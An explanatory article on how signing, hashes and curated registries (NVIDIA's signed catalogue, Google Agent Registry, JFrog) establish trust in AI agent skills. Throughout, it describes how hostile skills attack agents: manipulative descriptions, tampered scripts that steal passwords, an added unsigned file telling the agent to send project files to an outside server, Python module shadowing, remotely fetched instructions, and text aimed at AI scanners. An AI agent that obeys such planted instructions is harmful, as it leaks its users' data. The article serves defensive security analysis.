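# Publisher Signing and Curated Registries for AI Agent Skills: When Trust Carries Over

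## Skills, registries and what a signature can say

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that an AI agent loads when a task calls for it. The agent is a language model with tools to read and write files, run commands and open network connections, and it works through many steps with little supervision. Each skill covers one kind of work, such as filling in PDF forms or preparing a software release the way a particular company does it. People share skills much as programmers share software packages. Most who install a skill never read it and rely instead on the publisher who released it, the registry that lists it, or someone who reviewed it.

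Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025 and published it as an open standard that December. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), the company gave the standard on 22 October 2026 to a foundation it had set up with Block and OpenAI under the Linux Foundation. By then more than 70 agent platforms had adopted the format, including ChatGPT, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and VS Code. Anthropic also reports a million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. Jones, in *Agent Skills*, traces both figures to a single registry, skills.sh, so they exclude skills that companies share internally. Security guidance for people who write and install skills is still an item on a proposed roadmap.

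### What the folder holds and how an agent loads it

A skill needs only one file, SKILL.md, which opens with a short header. Agent Skills' *Specification* lists six fields for the header. The name and description are required, while the licence, compatibility notes, list of pre-approved tools and other metadata are optional. The instructions follow the header in ordinary prose, in any layout the author likes. The author can also add scripts, reference documents, templates and any other files to the skill's folder.

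None of the six fields is for a signature, a hash or a verified publisher. The specification's example includes an "author" entry under metadata, but this is free text, so anyone can enter any name. Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, written the day after the standard came out, called it "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified", giving the metadata field as his example. Kirschner (2026), in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, explains that Agent Plugins 1.0, a later format that bundles skills with other components, still leaves publisher identity, signatures and provenance (the record of where a skill came from and who released it) to each agent product.

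An agent loads skills in three stages to limit how much text the model has to process. At startup, it reads only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). When a request seems to match a description, the agent reads all of that skill's SKILL.md. It opens the supporting files only if the instructions direct it to them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) gives the example of a PDF skill whose SKILL.md points to two other files. Claude opens the one on filling in forms only when there is a form to fill in. The folder also has a Python script that extracts the fields from a PDF, which Claude can run without reading the script itself.

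That economy has a drawback, which Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*. Only the script's output comes back to the model, so the agent cannot observe what else the script did on the machine. The first stage is also risky, because a skill that someone installed and forgot still has its description in the agent's standing instructions. Nesbitt notes, in a post on the weak points of skill loaders and registries, that a hostile description there can steer the agent even if nobody has used the skill.

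### Why a skill acts with its user's permissions

A skill has no account or rights of its own. Nesbitt describes how, if the user has allowed the agent to run commands, edit files and use the network in a session, every installed skill can do all three. The exposure depends on where the agent runs. Li and colleagues give the example of a SKILL.md file that runs in a sandbox (an environment isolated from the rest of the machine) on Anthropic's API, but with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

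The header's list of tools is a poor limit on what a skill can do. It names tools that the skill may use without asking, so a skill can include both code and the exemption that lets the code run without approval. Claude Code applies the list, but Anthropic's toolkit for building agents does not read it.

An ordinary software package puts code on the machine. A skill can contain both code and instructions that the agent takes as guidance for its next decisions, so a reviewer has to examine the code, the instructions and how they interact. ChatGPT plugins, an earlier way of extending a chatbot that OpenAI ran until April 2024, avoided much of this. They ran on the provider's servers, and Li and colleagues recall that each had to pass a review before it appeared in the store.

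### From author to agent

A skill's author writes it, and its publisher, a person or an organisation, releases it under the publisher's name. The author and publisher are often the same, but not always. Jones recounts that at the marketing agency Brainlabs, employees in all sorts of jobs submit skills, and human reviewers check them before the company distributes them to its agents.

A registry is a catalogue through which people find and install skills. It may store the files or only link to them. Anyone with an account can list a skill in an open registry without prior human approval, while in a curated registry a curator decides which publishers or skills to admit. But according to Nesbitt, a curated marketplace is often just a file that lists other people's code repositories, and the curator has looked at names, descriptions and perhaps an introductory page, never at the full contents.

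The installer is whoever adds the skill to an agent, such as a user or an administrator acting for a whole company. Many products let the installer skip the registry and fetch a skill straight from a web address. Some also let the agent search a registry and install skills itself, and it then chooses largely by description. Nesbitt cites a study, *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, in which four models picked a manipulated variant over an equivalent original 77.6% of the time on average. One factor that made them more likely to pick the variant was a phrase such as "officially verified" in its description.

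The installer usually learns only the publisher's account name. Most registries take these names from GitHub, the code-hosting site. Li and colleagues assume in their threat model that an attacker can publish under any identity, because they know of no marketplace that ties publication to a verified one. An account name is therefore not enough to make someone a known publisher, meaning one whose real-world identity someone has established and who has something to lose by releasing a harmful skill.

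### Four claims in one word

Anthropic advises users to install skills only from "trusted sources", and to audit the files thoroughly when a source is less trusted. The advice is sensible as far as it goes. But a person who calls a skill trusted may be making any of four claims:

- integrity: these files are unchanged;
- release: this party released them;
- identity: this party is who it says it is;
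- harmlessness: the skill does no harm.

One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. For example, a famous company can publish a careless skill under its own name with every file intact, and a stranger with a made-up name can publish a useful and harmless one. Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence, and cryptography supplies only some of it.

### Hashes, signatures and trust anchors

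The simplest tool is the content hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same 64 characters, changing one letter gives a quite different result, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with a matching fingerprint. Someone who records the hash of the version they reviewed can later check whether they still have that version. Installing one exact version in this way is called pinning.

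Skill software often can't detect whether a skill's files have changed. Nesbitt finds that installers typically record a skill's name and version number but no hash, even when the registry has already computed one. A later download under the same name may therefore contain different files, and the installer has nothing to compare them with. Files can also change after installation. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code picks up edits to an installed skill within the running session. The files in use may then differ from those checked at installation, but the user's approval still applies.

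A hash identifies files. It gives no clue to who made them, and for that there is public-key signing. The publisher generates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and hands out the public one. To sign, the publisher computes the hash *h* of the files and combines it with the private key to produce a signature:

*s* = Sign(private key, *h*)

The installer computes a fresh hash *h′* from the files that arrived and runs

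Verify(public key, *h′*, *s*)

The check succeeds only if *h′* equals *h* and whoever made *s* had the matching private key. The publisher can safely publish the public key because nobody can derive the private key from it in any practical amount of time. A skill's signature has to cover the entire folder, including scripts, and directory-signing formats such as the one NVIDIA uses for its own skills are designed for this.

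A public key, though, doesn't show who owns it, so the installer still has to find out. One common solution is a certificate, a signed statement that a key belongs to a named party. The issuer of the certificate is supposed to have checked this, but someone also has to vouch for the issuer's own key. The chain ends at a trust anchor, a certificate or key that the installer's software accepts without further proof. Whoever chooses the trust anchor chooses whose identity checks count. The Agent Skills format has no trust anchor, so every product or company that wants to verify signatures must pick its own.

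The same technique can also be used to sign statements about a skill. An attestation is a signed statement about an artefact. For example, a build service may attest that it produced the files from a certain version of the source, or a scanner may attest that it found nothing suspicious on a certain day. The signature shows who made the statement, but whether the statement is true depends on how carefully that party worked. Other software registries have adopted provenance attestations, but Nesbitt finds them mostly absent for skills, even on some registries that already offer them for plugins.

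### A small example

Suppose a small firm, Alder, publishes a skill called invoice-reader. Its folder contains a SKILL.md and a script, extract.py, that pulls the totals out of invoices. Alder signs the folder, and a longtime customer who got the public key from Alder in person installs it.

Someone who runs a download mirror now adds a line to extract.py that copies the user's passwords to an outside server. The hash changes, so the check against Alder's key fails, and software that enforces the check refuses the skill. Signatures handle this case well. The altered folder fails on integrity, and there is no longer any evidence that Alder released it.

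The attacker tries again, this time generating his own key pair. He types "alder" into the author field, signs the altered folder and lists it on an open registry with his public key. The signature check succeeds because the holder of that key did sign and release exactly these files. The name is false, but no computation on the files can reveal that. Someone has to find out whether the key belongs to Alder, for instance by asking the firm through a channel it is known to control, and then share the result in a form installers can use. The reliability of this identity check depends on how carefully it was done.

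In a third version, an Alder employee with a grudge adds the line. The signature and certificate are valid and the key is Alder's, but the skill steals passwords. The installer would see the same thing if a thief had copied Alder's private key, because a signature shows only that someone holding the key signed the skill. The installer has to assume that the holder is still the publisher. In both cases, the only defence left is to judge the skill's content.

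That judgement is hard to make. Li and colleagues observe that to show a skill stays within its purpose, a reviewer would need a statement of that purpose precise enough to check against, and a one-paragraph description isn't precise enough. Some of what a skill does may not be in its folder. If the instructions tell the agent to fetch a web page and follow it, whoever controls the page can later change the skill's behaviour while the hash and the signature stay valid. A skill can also cause harm without malice. Li and colleagues cite a scan of 42,447 skills, published in January 2026, that found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of them. A vulnerability may never hurt anyone, but the figure is a reason not to assume a skill is harmless because its publisher means well.

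Now suppose the customer recommends invoice-reader to a colleague at another firm, or a registry lists it for thousands of strangers. The hash is the same on every machine, and the signature check gives the same result for everyone who has the right public key. But the colleague has never dealt with Alder, and she may have found the key on the same page as the skill. She must trust someone else's check of Alder's identity. She must also trust someone else's judgement that the skill is safe, which may be based on an earlier version or a machine with less to steal. She is relying on another party's judgement of Alder (referral trust), whereas the customer relied on Alder's own work (functional trust). Which of the four claims still holds when a skill passes to someone who has never dealt with its publisher?

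## NVIDIA's signed catalogue: a known publisher vouches for its own skills

NVIDIA makes graphics processors and the software that runs on them. It also publishes skills that teach agents to use that software, and signs them with its own key. Because the publisher is known, someone who installs one of these skills only has to verify that the files come from NVIDIA and decide whether NVIDIA is careful enough for her, without needing a third party's opinion of an unknown author.

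The catalogue is a public GitHub repository. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, the repository was created on 25 February 2026 and held 39 skills in early June. By August, NVIDIA listed about 340. The company calls them "NVIDIA-verified". In a May 2026 post, NVIDIA used "verified" for skills it had catalogued, scanned, signed and documented. It later added a test of whether the skill improves an agent's work.

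### From the product team to the catalogue

NVIDIA's example is cuOpt, which it describes as an engine for linear programming, mixed-integer programming and routing problems. One of its skills, cuopt-multi-objective-exploration, is for problems with conflicting aims, such as low cost and good service. The skill has the agent run cuOpt many times with different priorities and lay out the trade-offs.

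The cuOpt team keeps the skill in its own repository, next to the product's source code, so people who know the software can correct the skill when the software changes. According to NVIDIA's post, the publishing process "can include" human review as well as automated checks, so a person may not read every skill.

NVIDIA next scans the skill with SkillSpector, its security scanner for skills. SkillSpector looks for ordinary software problems, such as vulnerable dependencies or code that reads credentials, and for problems specific to agents, such as hidden instructions or a description that doesn't match what the scripts do. The scan gives NVIDIA a chance to stop a bad skill before release, although no scanner catches everything. NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* places SkillSpector in the first of three tiers of a larger tool, SkillEvaluator. Skill authors must fix high-risk findings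 or record why they accept them. The second tier looks for skills that duplicate one already in the catalogue.

In the third tier, agents attempt the same tasks with and without the skill. For the multi-objective skill, NVIDIA's *Evaluation Report* (2026) records three tasks, which Claude Code and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) each attempted twice. With the skill, Claude Code scored 82% on correctness and Codex scored 78%, which were 27 and 15 points higher than without it. Both agents scored 100% on security with and without the skill, but six attempts per agent provide little evidence about a harm that appears only in unusual conditions.

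The skill card is a short document that is supposed to record what the skill does, who owns it, its licence and its known risks, so that an installer doesn't have to work these out from the files. Under NVIDIA's *Release Checklist*, the owner should be a person or an accountable team, and each known risk should have a specific mitigation. The June card for the multi-objective skill falls short on both points. It lists the owner as "NVIDIA" and includes only one general risk, that the skill could give incorrect or misleading guidance. The mitigation is to review and scan the skill before deployment. In the list of completed tests, agent red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the agent misbehave) is ticked, but network security and product security are not. The card also doesn't list the files, tools or outside services that the skill may use.

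Signing comes next, and this skill was signed in public. On 4 June 2026 a member of the cuOpt project opened a pull request, which is a proposed change that others can review before it goes in. In *ci*, rgsl888prabhu (2026) added a blank line to SKILL.md so that the system would register a change, then started the evaluation with a typed command. An NVIDIA service account added the evaluation report, the skill card and the signature. A colleague then asked whether the skill's name might confuse agents if cuOpt later gained multi-objective features of its own, but she left the question for later. The change went in the same day.

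NVIDIA's documented order puts signing after review, but the signature was already in the skill's folder when she raised her question. The skill's text had come in through an earlier pull request, and someone may well have reviewed it then, but an outsider can't tell that from the signature. CodeRabbit, an automated reviewer, also flagged that it could find no record on GitHub of a successful validation run. The signature shows that NVIDIA released the evaluation report with the skill, but the installer has to trust NVIDIA's account of how the evaluation went.

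In the last step, a daily synchronisation copies skills from the product repositories into the catalogue and drops any that lack a signature, a skill card or a set of test tasks. By August NVIDIA had added a check for what it calls signature drift, presumably files that no longer match their signature. The catalogue therefore gives people installing skills one place to look and a minimum set of documents for every skill.

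### What the signature file contains

NVIDIA signs skills in the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format, named after the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The format was meant for machine-learning models, which, like skills, come as many files that belong together. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced the first full version of the model-signing software, which Sigstore (a project for signing software) developed with OpenSSF, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer.

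To sign a folder, the software goes through four steps:

1. It computes a hash of each file.
2. It writes the name and hash of every file into one list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the private key.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the certificates in a separate file, which for NVIDIA's skills is skill.oms.sig.

If the folder has *k* files with names *n₁* to *nₖ* and hashes *h₁* to *hₖ*, the manifest and signature are

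*L* = {(*n₁*, *h₁*), …, (*nₖ*, *hₖ*)}

*s* = Sign(private key, *L*)

One signature covers any number of files, because changing a file changes its hash, and changing the manifest invalidates *s*. Engineers call such a signature detached because it sits in its own file and leaves the skill's other files unchanged. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the format wraps the manifest and the signature in one envelope so that nobody has to keep track of two files.

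The multi-objective skill had four files besides the signature when NVIDIA signed it in June. Its manifest gives these hashes, shortened here to their first eight characters:

| File | Purpose | Hash begins |
|---|---|---|
| SKILL.md | instructions for the agent | 2e55e489 |
| skill-card.md | owner, licence, risks | b2ec499b |
| BENCHMARK.md | evaluation report | d6340004 |
| evals/evals.json | test tasks | bd246a0b |

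To check the folder, an installer needs the folder, the signature file skill.oms.sig, NVIDIA's root certificate as the trust anchor, and a program that can read the signature format, such as the free model-signing tool. The command in NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* runs this tool on the folder with the signature file and root certificate.

The program follows the certificates in the signature file up to the root certificate that the installer supplied. It uses the signing certificate's public key to check the signature on the manifest. Then it hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the manifest. The installer doesn't need an NVIDIA account or any secret.

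### One byte changed, one file removed, one file added

Suppose someone tampers with the four-file skill after NVIDIA has signed it.

He changes one letter in SKILL.md. The file's hash no longer begins with 2e55e489, so the check fails. He could write the new hash into the manifest, but that would invalidate NVIDIA's signature on it, and he can't make a new signature without NVIDIA's private key.

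On another copy, he deletes evals/evals.json. The check fails again because the manifest still lists the file but the program can't find it.

On a third copy, he leaves all four files alone and adds a fifth, setup-notes.md, with instructions to send the user's project files to an outside server. Every hash in the manifest still matches. By default, the check fails because the program requires the folder to have exactly the files in the manifest. With the option `--ignore-unsigned-files`, the check passes because the program requires only that the files in the manifest be present and unchanged.

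| Change | Strict check | Check that ignores unsigned files |
|---|---|---|
| One byte of SKILL.md changed | fails | fails |
| evals/evals.json removed | fails | fails |
| setup-notes.md added | fails | passes |

NVIDIA's signing instructions use the strict check by default. For production releases, the company advises against the looser check unless there is a documented reason to allow extra files, and its release checklist also uses the strict command. But the sample commands in NVIDIA's post and on the catalogue's front page both include `--ignore-unsigned-files`, which selects the looser check. NVIDIA gives no reason for the difference. It also states on the front page that a successful check confirms nobody has modified the skill's contents since signing. When unsigned files are ignored, that is true only of the files in the manifest.

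A stray text file in a machine-learning model's folder may do no harm, because the program that loads the model doesn't use it. An agent, however, can list a folder and open whatever looks relevant, and it may treat what it reads as guidance. The agent might never open setup-notes.md, since the signed SKILL.md doesn't mention it, but it could easily look for a file with a name like that if it hits a problem during installation.

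Attackers can exploit skills with scripts more reliably. When Python runs a script, it normally searches the script's own folder for imported modules before it searches the installed libraries. If a signed script uses the common library requests, an attacker can put an unsigned file called requests.py beside it, and Python can run that file instead of the library. The looser check still passes because the signed script is unchanged from NVIDIA's release.

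Even the strict check doesn't cover every file. The signer left out four paths, according to the June manifest: .git, .gitattributes, .gitignore and .github. These normally hold housekeeping files for the code repository, and leaving them out lets a skill pass after someone has copied it through Git. NVIDIA's claim that the signature covers every file in the folder doesn't hold for these paths. Deleting them doesn't affect the signature, so a cautious company can do that before giving an agent access to the folder.

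### Why another company can repeat the check

The signature travels with the skill's files. By August, NVIDIA was distributing its skills through GitHub, the registries skills.sh and ClawHub, and plugins for Claude Code and Codex. NVIDIA says recipients can likewise verify its signed models no matter which host serves them.

Suppose a delivery firm's server holds a private copy of the cuOpt skills, which an engineer downloaded months ago from a mirror she knew little about. A colleague can run the strict check on his copy with NVIDIA's root certificate. If it passes, he knows that the mirror, the engineer and the firm's server didn't alter the files, without having to trust any of them on that point. In the Alder example, the colleague had to rely on someone else's check of the publisher's key. Here he needs only the root certificate from outside, and it is the same for every skill in the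 catalogue.

That single certificate is useful because NVIDIA's skills come from several GitHub accounts. Ecosyste.ms lists the skills for Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for running models across many machines, under the account ai-dynamo, and those for the numerical library cuPyNumeric under nv-legate. Without the shared root certificate, an installer who knew only the account names would have to find out whether NVIDIA controls each one.

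So three of the four claims carry over to a stranger: the files are unchanged, the holder of a certified key released them, and that holder is NVIDIA. Anyone with the right certificate can check all three themselves.

The signature can't establish that a skill is harmless, but the stranger may already have other reasons to rely on NVIDIA. A firm that uses the cuOpt solver runs NVIDIA's code on its own machines, and it can hold NVIDIA to account through contracts, support channels and the company's reputation. If the firm is content to run the solver, it has fairly good grounds to accept NVIDIA's instructions for using it. This is functional trust in a publisher the firm already deals with, and it doesn't require a third party's recommendation.

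That argument has limits. Through the agent, a skill may reach email or customer records that the solver never uses. Competence at building optimisation software is also weak evidence of competence at writing safe instructions for agents. The argument fails for a firm that has no dealings with NVIDIA and knows only that the company is large. Such a firm learns who published the skill but still has to decide how much to trust that publisher.

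NVIDIA also no longer vouches for a skill that a firm has edited. If the firm adds its own delivery rules to SKILL.md, the signature check fails, as it should, because NVIDIA never released that text. The firm can sign the edited folder with its own key, and anyone who uses the folder then relies on the firm for the changes. OMS allows this because, as OpenSSF explains, it works with a company's private certificates, self-signed certificates and plain keys.

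### Where the certificate comes from

The check works only if the installer has the genuine root certificate. She can't recognize it by name, since anyone can create a certificate named "NVIDIA Agent Capabilities CA", like the real one. The signature file includes a copy of the root, but an attacker can substitute his own, along with his own signing certificate and a valid signature on a harmful skill. The check exposes him only if the installer compares his root with the genuine one, obtained from somewhere else. If she gets the certificate from the same malicious mirror as the skill, the harmful skill will pass the check.

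In May 2026, NVIDIA's signing instructions included the certificate's file name but not where to get it. By July they included a command to download it from the same GitHub repository that holds the skills. Someone who starts from NVIDIA's documentation site at least learns the right repository from NVIDIA's own domain, which protects them from mirrors and from impostors with similar account names.

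The signature check doesn't protect a new user if an attacker gains control of the repository. The attacker could replace the skills, signatures and certificate together, and a newcomer who downloaded all three would see a successful check. A company that had saved the old certificate would see a failure. NVIDIA's checklist for installers includes confirming that the certificates come from the expected publisher, but the instructions don't provide a fingerprint of the root certificate to compare with. If NVIDIA also published the fingerprint elsewhere, such as on its main website, an attacker would have to compromise both places.

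Until there is one, a company can fetch the root certificate once, ask its NVIDIA contact to confirm the fingerprint, and store the certificate where the installation software can't change it. It would seldom have to repeat this, because the root is valid until the end of 9999, even though the certificate that signed the June skill expires in April 2028. If the company stored the wrong root and nobody noticed, the mistake would last just as long.

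NVIDIA's system also lacks a safeguard that OMS can support, a public log of signatures. Sigstore's own signing service records signatures in such a log, so a publisher can watch for any it didn't make. NVIDIA uses its own certificates instead, and the June signature has no log entry. Outsiders therefore can't see everything NVIDIA's key has signed, which would matter most if someone had stolen a copy of the key.

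### Who runs the check

A signature protects users only if someone checks it. NVIDIA recommends that installers, or the automated systems companies use to test and deploy software, verify each skill before installation. But installation and verification are separate steps in the catalogue's instructions. Users install a skill with a command-line tool from Vercel, a web-hosting company. To verify it, they have to install a second program, obtain the certificate and run another command. People who follow only the quick-start instructions install the skill without verifying it.

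NVIDIA gives installation commands for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Kiro and Snowflake's coding agent, but it doesn't name any agent that verifies a skill's signature when loading it. One of them might do so even though NVIDIA doesn't mention it, but the Agent Skills format doesn't require it. For now, anyone installing a skill should assume that their agent will load an altered NVIDIA skill just as it would an intact one.

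NVIDIA's post also describes an agent that loads the skill card alongside the skill, so that no one has to audit each installation by hand. But the signature needs to be verified before the agent reads the card, because a tamperer could have changed the card too. Otherwise, the agent may be reading a description that the attacker wrote. Even a genuine card contains only what NVIDIA put in it, which was little for the multi-objective skill.

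NVIDIA tells people installing a skill to run the signature check on the final installed folder, because the installation tool may have changed something. But Claude Code picks up later edits to an installed skill, so one successful check doesn't cover changes made afterward. A company can make the folder read-only after the check, or repeat the check before each session. It also has to repeat the check after every update, because the updated files come with a new signature.

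A successful check doesn't mean the skill is current, either. The signed manifest has the skill's name and the hashes of its files, but no version number or date. A mirror could serve an old version with a known flaw, and the signature would still be valid. The skill card gives a version, 26.08.00 for the June copy, which the installer can compare with the catalogue herself, since the verification command doesn't.

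### How many skills, and whether signing is still an experiment

NVIDIA doesn't publish a count of signed skills, but its rules bar unsigned ones from the catalogue, so the catalogue's size is a fair estimate. It held about 340 skills in August 2026, and on 4 December skills.sh's *nvidia/skills* page listed some 460. The true December figure was probably a little higher, because the page showed nothing under Decision Optimization, the group for cuOpt. These estimates rely on NVIDIA's account of its own process, which an outsider could test by downloading the catalogue and running the strict check on every folder.

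The May post describes NVIDIA as "publicly experimenting" with signing, and it still had that wording in November. But the catalogue's roadmap already listed the signing of every published skill as finished in early June, and the signing instructions treat it as routine, so the post's wording looks like a leftover from the launch. NVIDIA does still label the tool that decides whether a skill is fit to publish "Experimental". NVIDIA's *SkillEvaluator* describes support for the tool as best-effort, with no guaranteed level of service.

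### What NVIDIA examined before it signed

NVIDIA acknowledges the main limit in its signing instructions, which say that a signature "does not prove a skill is safe", only that the released skill is the one somebody signed. A company that accepts NVIDIA's skills because they are signed therefore also relies on NVIDIA's decision about what to examine.

In June 2026, NVIDIA's release checklist called for teams to run SkillSpector on the complete skill folder. By November, the scan used to decide on release skipped several subfolders, including the one with the test tasks, and excluded any findings in the skill card and the evaluation report. The signature still covers all of these files. Under the November rules, SKILL.md would be the only one of the cuOpt skill's four files in which a security finding could block release.

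Some of this is sensible, because test tasks may include hostile text on purpose to see how an agent handles it, and a scanner would flag it each time. NVIDIA tells authors not to cut test material just to satisfy a broader scan. But the tests are installed with the rest of the skill, and the installer's agent can read them. If she deletes the test folder to be safe, the signature check fails whichever setting she uses, because a signed file is missing.

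She can still run SkillSpector on the complete folder herself and read whatever it flags. NVIDIA acknowledges that this scan is broader than its own. She could also verify the full folder first and then give her agent a copy without the tests. Verification would always fail on that copy, so she would have to keep the verified original and compare the copy's files with it.

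## Google's Agent Registry and company registries: passing a publisher's standing to an organisation

NVIDIA leaves each installer to fetch the right certificate and run the check. A company with thousands of employees may prefer to do this once and give everyone a list of skills they can use. Google Cloud's Agent Registry is a service for keeping such a list. Google's own skills appear in it as soon as a company sets it up, and the company can add others. Google uses names to help employees tell the two kinds apart.

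### Publishers that only Google can create

Every skill in Agent Registry belongs to a publisher, and each publisher has a domain or prefix that marks its skills. According to Google Cloud's *Review skill publisher details*, "Google controls publisher creation, updates, and deletions", so customers can look up publishers but can't add one. Google's own publishers have domain names, such as cloud.google.com. Skills that customers register go under a default publisher called "private", and their identifiers start with private-.

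Name-squatting is taking a name that people will mistake for someone else's. Agent Registry prevents this by adding the identifier's prefix itself, so someone who claims Google's name, as the attacker claimed Alder's, ends up with an identifier like private-google-tools.

These rules were current in late October 2026. An earlier version of the same page reserved the prefix google- for Google Cloud's verified skills and put "Google-internal administrators" in charge of publishers. The newer version mentions neither. Skill Registry, a separate Google product, reserves a different prefix, gcp-, according to Google Cloud's *Create and manage skills*. A company shouldn't teach its staff to recognise Google's skills by one prefix, because the prefix may differ in another product or change by next year.

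The guide describes two tiers of publisher, Google-managed and private. Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference for programmers, lists a third, for verified "enterprise partner publishers", and gives "snowflake-" as a sample prefix (Snowflake is a data-storage company). Google may therefore be preparing to admit partners. A customer who installed a partner's skill would rely on Google's check of that partner, which is referral trust. Google's own skills involve no third party to check, and the customer already runs software on Google's machines.

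### A record in place of a signature

The publisher record has six fields: a resource name, the prefix, a display name, the tier, and links to documentation and support. None holds a key or certificate, so the customer can't verify the publisher independently and relies on Google to assign the names correctly and keep the record accurate.

Google's record covers the skill listed under a name in the registry, and nothing in the skill's files refers to it. A customer therefore can't use the record to check a copy from an unknown mirror, as they could with NVIDIA's signature. If someone at Google changed the record by mistake, the customer would have nothing to compare it with.

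The record has practical advantages. Nobody has to obtain a root certificate or install a second program, and a registry can withdraw a skill for everyone at once, whereas a signature stays valid on every existing copy.

### Registering an NVIDIA skill by hand

Suppose the delivery firm wants its staff to find NVIDIA's multi-objective cuOpt skill in Agent Registry. An engineer downloads the skill's folder, runs the strict signature check and packs it into a ZIP archive. Google Cloud's *Register skills* lists the checks the registry runs on upload. The archive can be at most 500 KB zipped and 10 MB unpacked, with no file over 1 MB and no more than eight levels of folders. SKILL.md needs a valid header. None of the listed checks concerns signatures. If the engineer has to edit a file to pass the checks, NVIDIA's signature will no longer match.

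She enters an identifier, a display name and a description, but Google doesn't let her choose the publisher. Going by Google's documented rules, her colleagues should then see something like this:

| Field | What an employee sees | Who decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | the default private publisher | Google |
| Identifier | private-cuopt-multi-objective-exploration | the engineer, with Google's prefix |
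| Display name | perhaps "NVIDIA cuOpt trade-offs" | the engineer |
| Description | any text | the engineer |

The skill also has a longer formal name, which contains the firm's own project number where a Google skill's name has the publisher's identifier. For the rest of the details page, Google Cloud's *Manage skills* lists the active version, the date of the last update, custom metadata and the revision history, but no signature.

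The registry therefore keeps no verified record that NVIDIA published the skill. NVIDIA's name appears only if the engineer types it, and anyone with the same role could type it on a different skill.

The signature file probably remains in the stored skill. It is an ordinary file in the archive, and Google says stored revisions are immutable and doesn't mention removing any files. If a colleague downloads the skill and gets the same files back, the strict check should pass for him too, provided he knows the signature file is there and has NVIDIA's root certificate. This is an inference, since Google's instructions don't cover publisher signatures.

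Most employees won't go to that trouble. They will trust that the engineer got the folder from NVIDIA, checked it and left it unchanged. They also rely on everyone else who can manage the entry, because a colleague with the same role can activate a different revision under the same name.

The firm can make this reliance more reasonable. It can record in the description who checked the signature, when, and on which version, although the registry won't verify any of that. It can keep a new skill in the Draft state, which blocks downloads, until someone has reviewed it. It can also disable a skill that turns out to be harmful, so that agents can no longer fetch it. But Google's standard role lets the same person register and activate a skill. To guarantee that a second person reviews it, the firm would have to create narrower roles or enforce its own rule.

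### A company signs what it has approved

A company can also sign the skills it accepts. Google Cloud's tutorial *Distribute agentic skills with API hub* shows how to do this with two open-source tools and API hub, Google's catalogue for the interfaces between a company's programs. The skill's author uses skill-publisher to compress the skill's folder, sign its manifest, upload the package to Google's storage and list it in API hub. Employees use skill-finder to search the catalogue, check the package's signature against a locally stored public key, and install the files.

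The company signs packages with its own key. A setup script generates the key pair and stores the private key on the machine where it runs. The signature means that someone with the company's key released the package. Whether it also means the company approved the skill depends on who has the key. If every author has a copy, an employee learns only that some colleague published the skill. The signature can indicate a review if one reviewer holds the key and signs only what she has examined. The tutorial doesn't include a review step, so the company has to add one.

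The key is stored separately from the packages, so an attacker who can overwrite the packages still can't make skill-finder accept the altered versions. If the delivery firm packages NVIDIA's folder unchanged, NVIDIA's signature file should still be inside the firm's signed package. An employee could then confirm both that NVIDIA released the files and that the firm accepted them.

The approval applies only within a single deployment, because each deployment has its own trust anchor. A subsidiary that runs its own copy won't accept the parent company's signatures until someone adds the parent's public key. Staff also have to replace keys by hand, although the system can accept old and new keys together during the change.

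One weakness of the tutorial is that its first command downloads the installer for both tools from the current version on GitHub and runs it immediately. A company could therefore pin every skill it uses without pinning the program that checks them. The company would do better to review one version of the tools and distribute that.

### JFrog's scan and signed evidence

JFrog sells Artifactory, which companies use to store software packages. Its skills registry adds an automated scan before installation. According to JFrog's *Get Started with the Skills Registry*, after an employee publishes a skill, JFrog's scanner Xray examines it, usually within minutes. Colleagues can install the skill if the verdict is "Not malicious", but the registry blocks installation if it is "Suspicious" or "Malicious".

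Xray uses AI agents to read the skill, so a hostile skill can include text meant to manipulate them into giving a good verdict. JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills* describes several agents that cross-check one another, and a further check for signs that the skill has manipulated any of them. It gives no figures for how often this works.

JFrog's *Agent Skills are the New Packages of AI* describes two signed statements that the registry can hold about a skill. JFrog's platform creates the first automatically after the scan, to assert that JFrog scanned the skill and got a particular result. JFrog doesn't name the key used to sign it, but it is presumably one of its own. The second, a provenance statement, is optional. The uploader signs it with a private key they supply, to assert where the files came from and that they are unchanged. Without a key, the upload still goes through, but there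 is no provenance statement.

For an outside publisher's skill, "where the files came from" means the employee who uploaded them. JFrog supports only local repositories for skills, so the registry can't mirror someone else's catalogue. If the engineer uploads and signs the cuOpt skill, a colleague's software checks her signature against a public key stored in Artifactory and doesn't use NVIDIA's key. The catalogue may show NVIDIA as the author, but Artifactory takes that name from the free text in the header of SKILL.md.

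If the check fails in an automated build, the installation stops by default. A person at a terminal can choose to proceed anyway.

A company can also restrict which skills run in a project, for instance by listing the permitted versions. This is the clearest form of internal approval in JFrog's system. Someone approves a specific version, and the registry doesn't allow published versions to change, so the approval can't silently extend to new files.

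The restrictions have gaps, however. According to JFrog's *Govern the Skills Registry*, enforcement is still a preview feature, and until an administrator turns it on, the policies don't stop any skill from running. People with the role "Model Governor" can use an unknown skill without a scan or a policy check. Cursor, one of the supported coding agents, loads a skill's full text into the conversation even if the skill is blocked, so hostile instructions could still reach the model.

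### The review standards at Anthropic and OpenAI

Someone without a company registry may use the directory run by her agent's maker. Anthropic and OpenAI each list plugins, which can bundle skills with other tools, and publish a review standard.

Anthropic (2026) applies its Software Directory Policy to skill folders as well as plugins. The policy requires a skill's description to match exactly what the skill does, and prohibits hidden or encoded instructions. A skill also may not direct Claude to fetch and follow instructions from an outside source, such as a web page whose owner can change the skill's behaviour after review.

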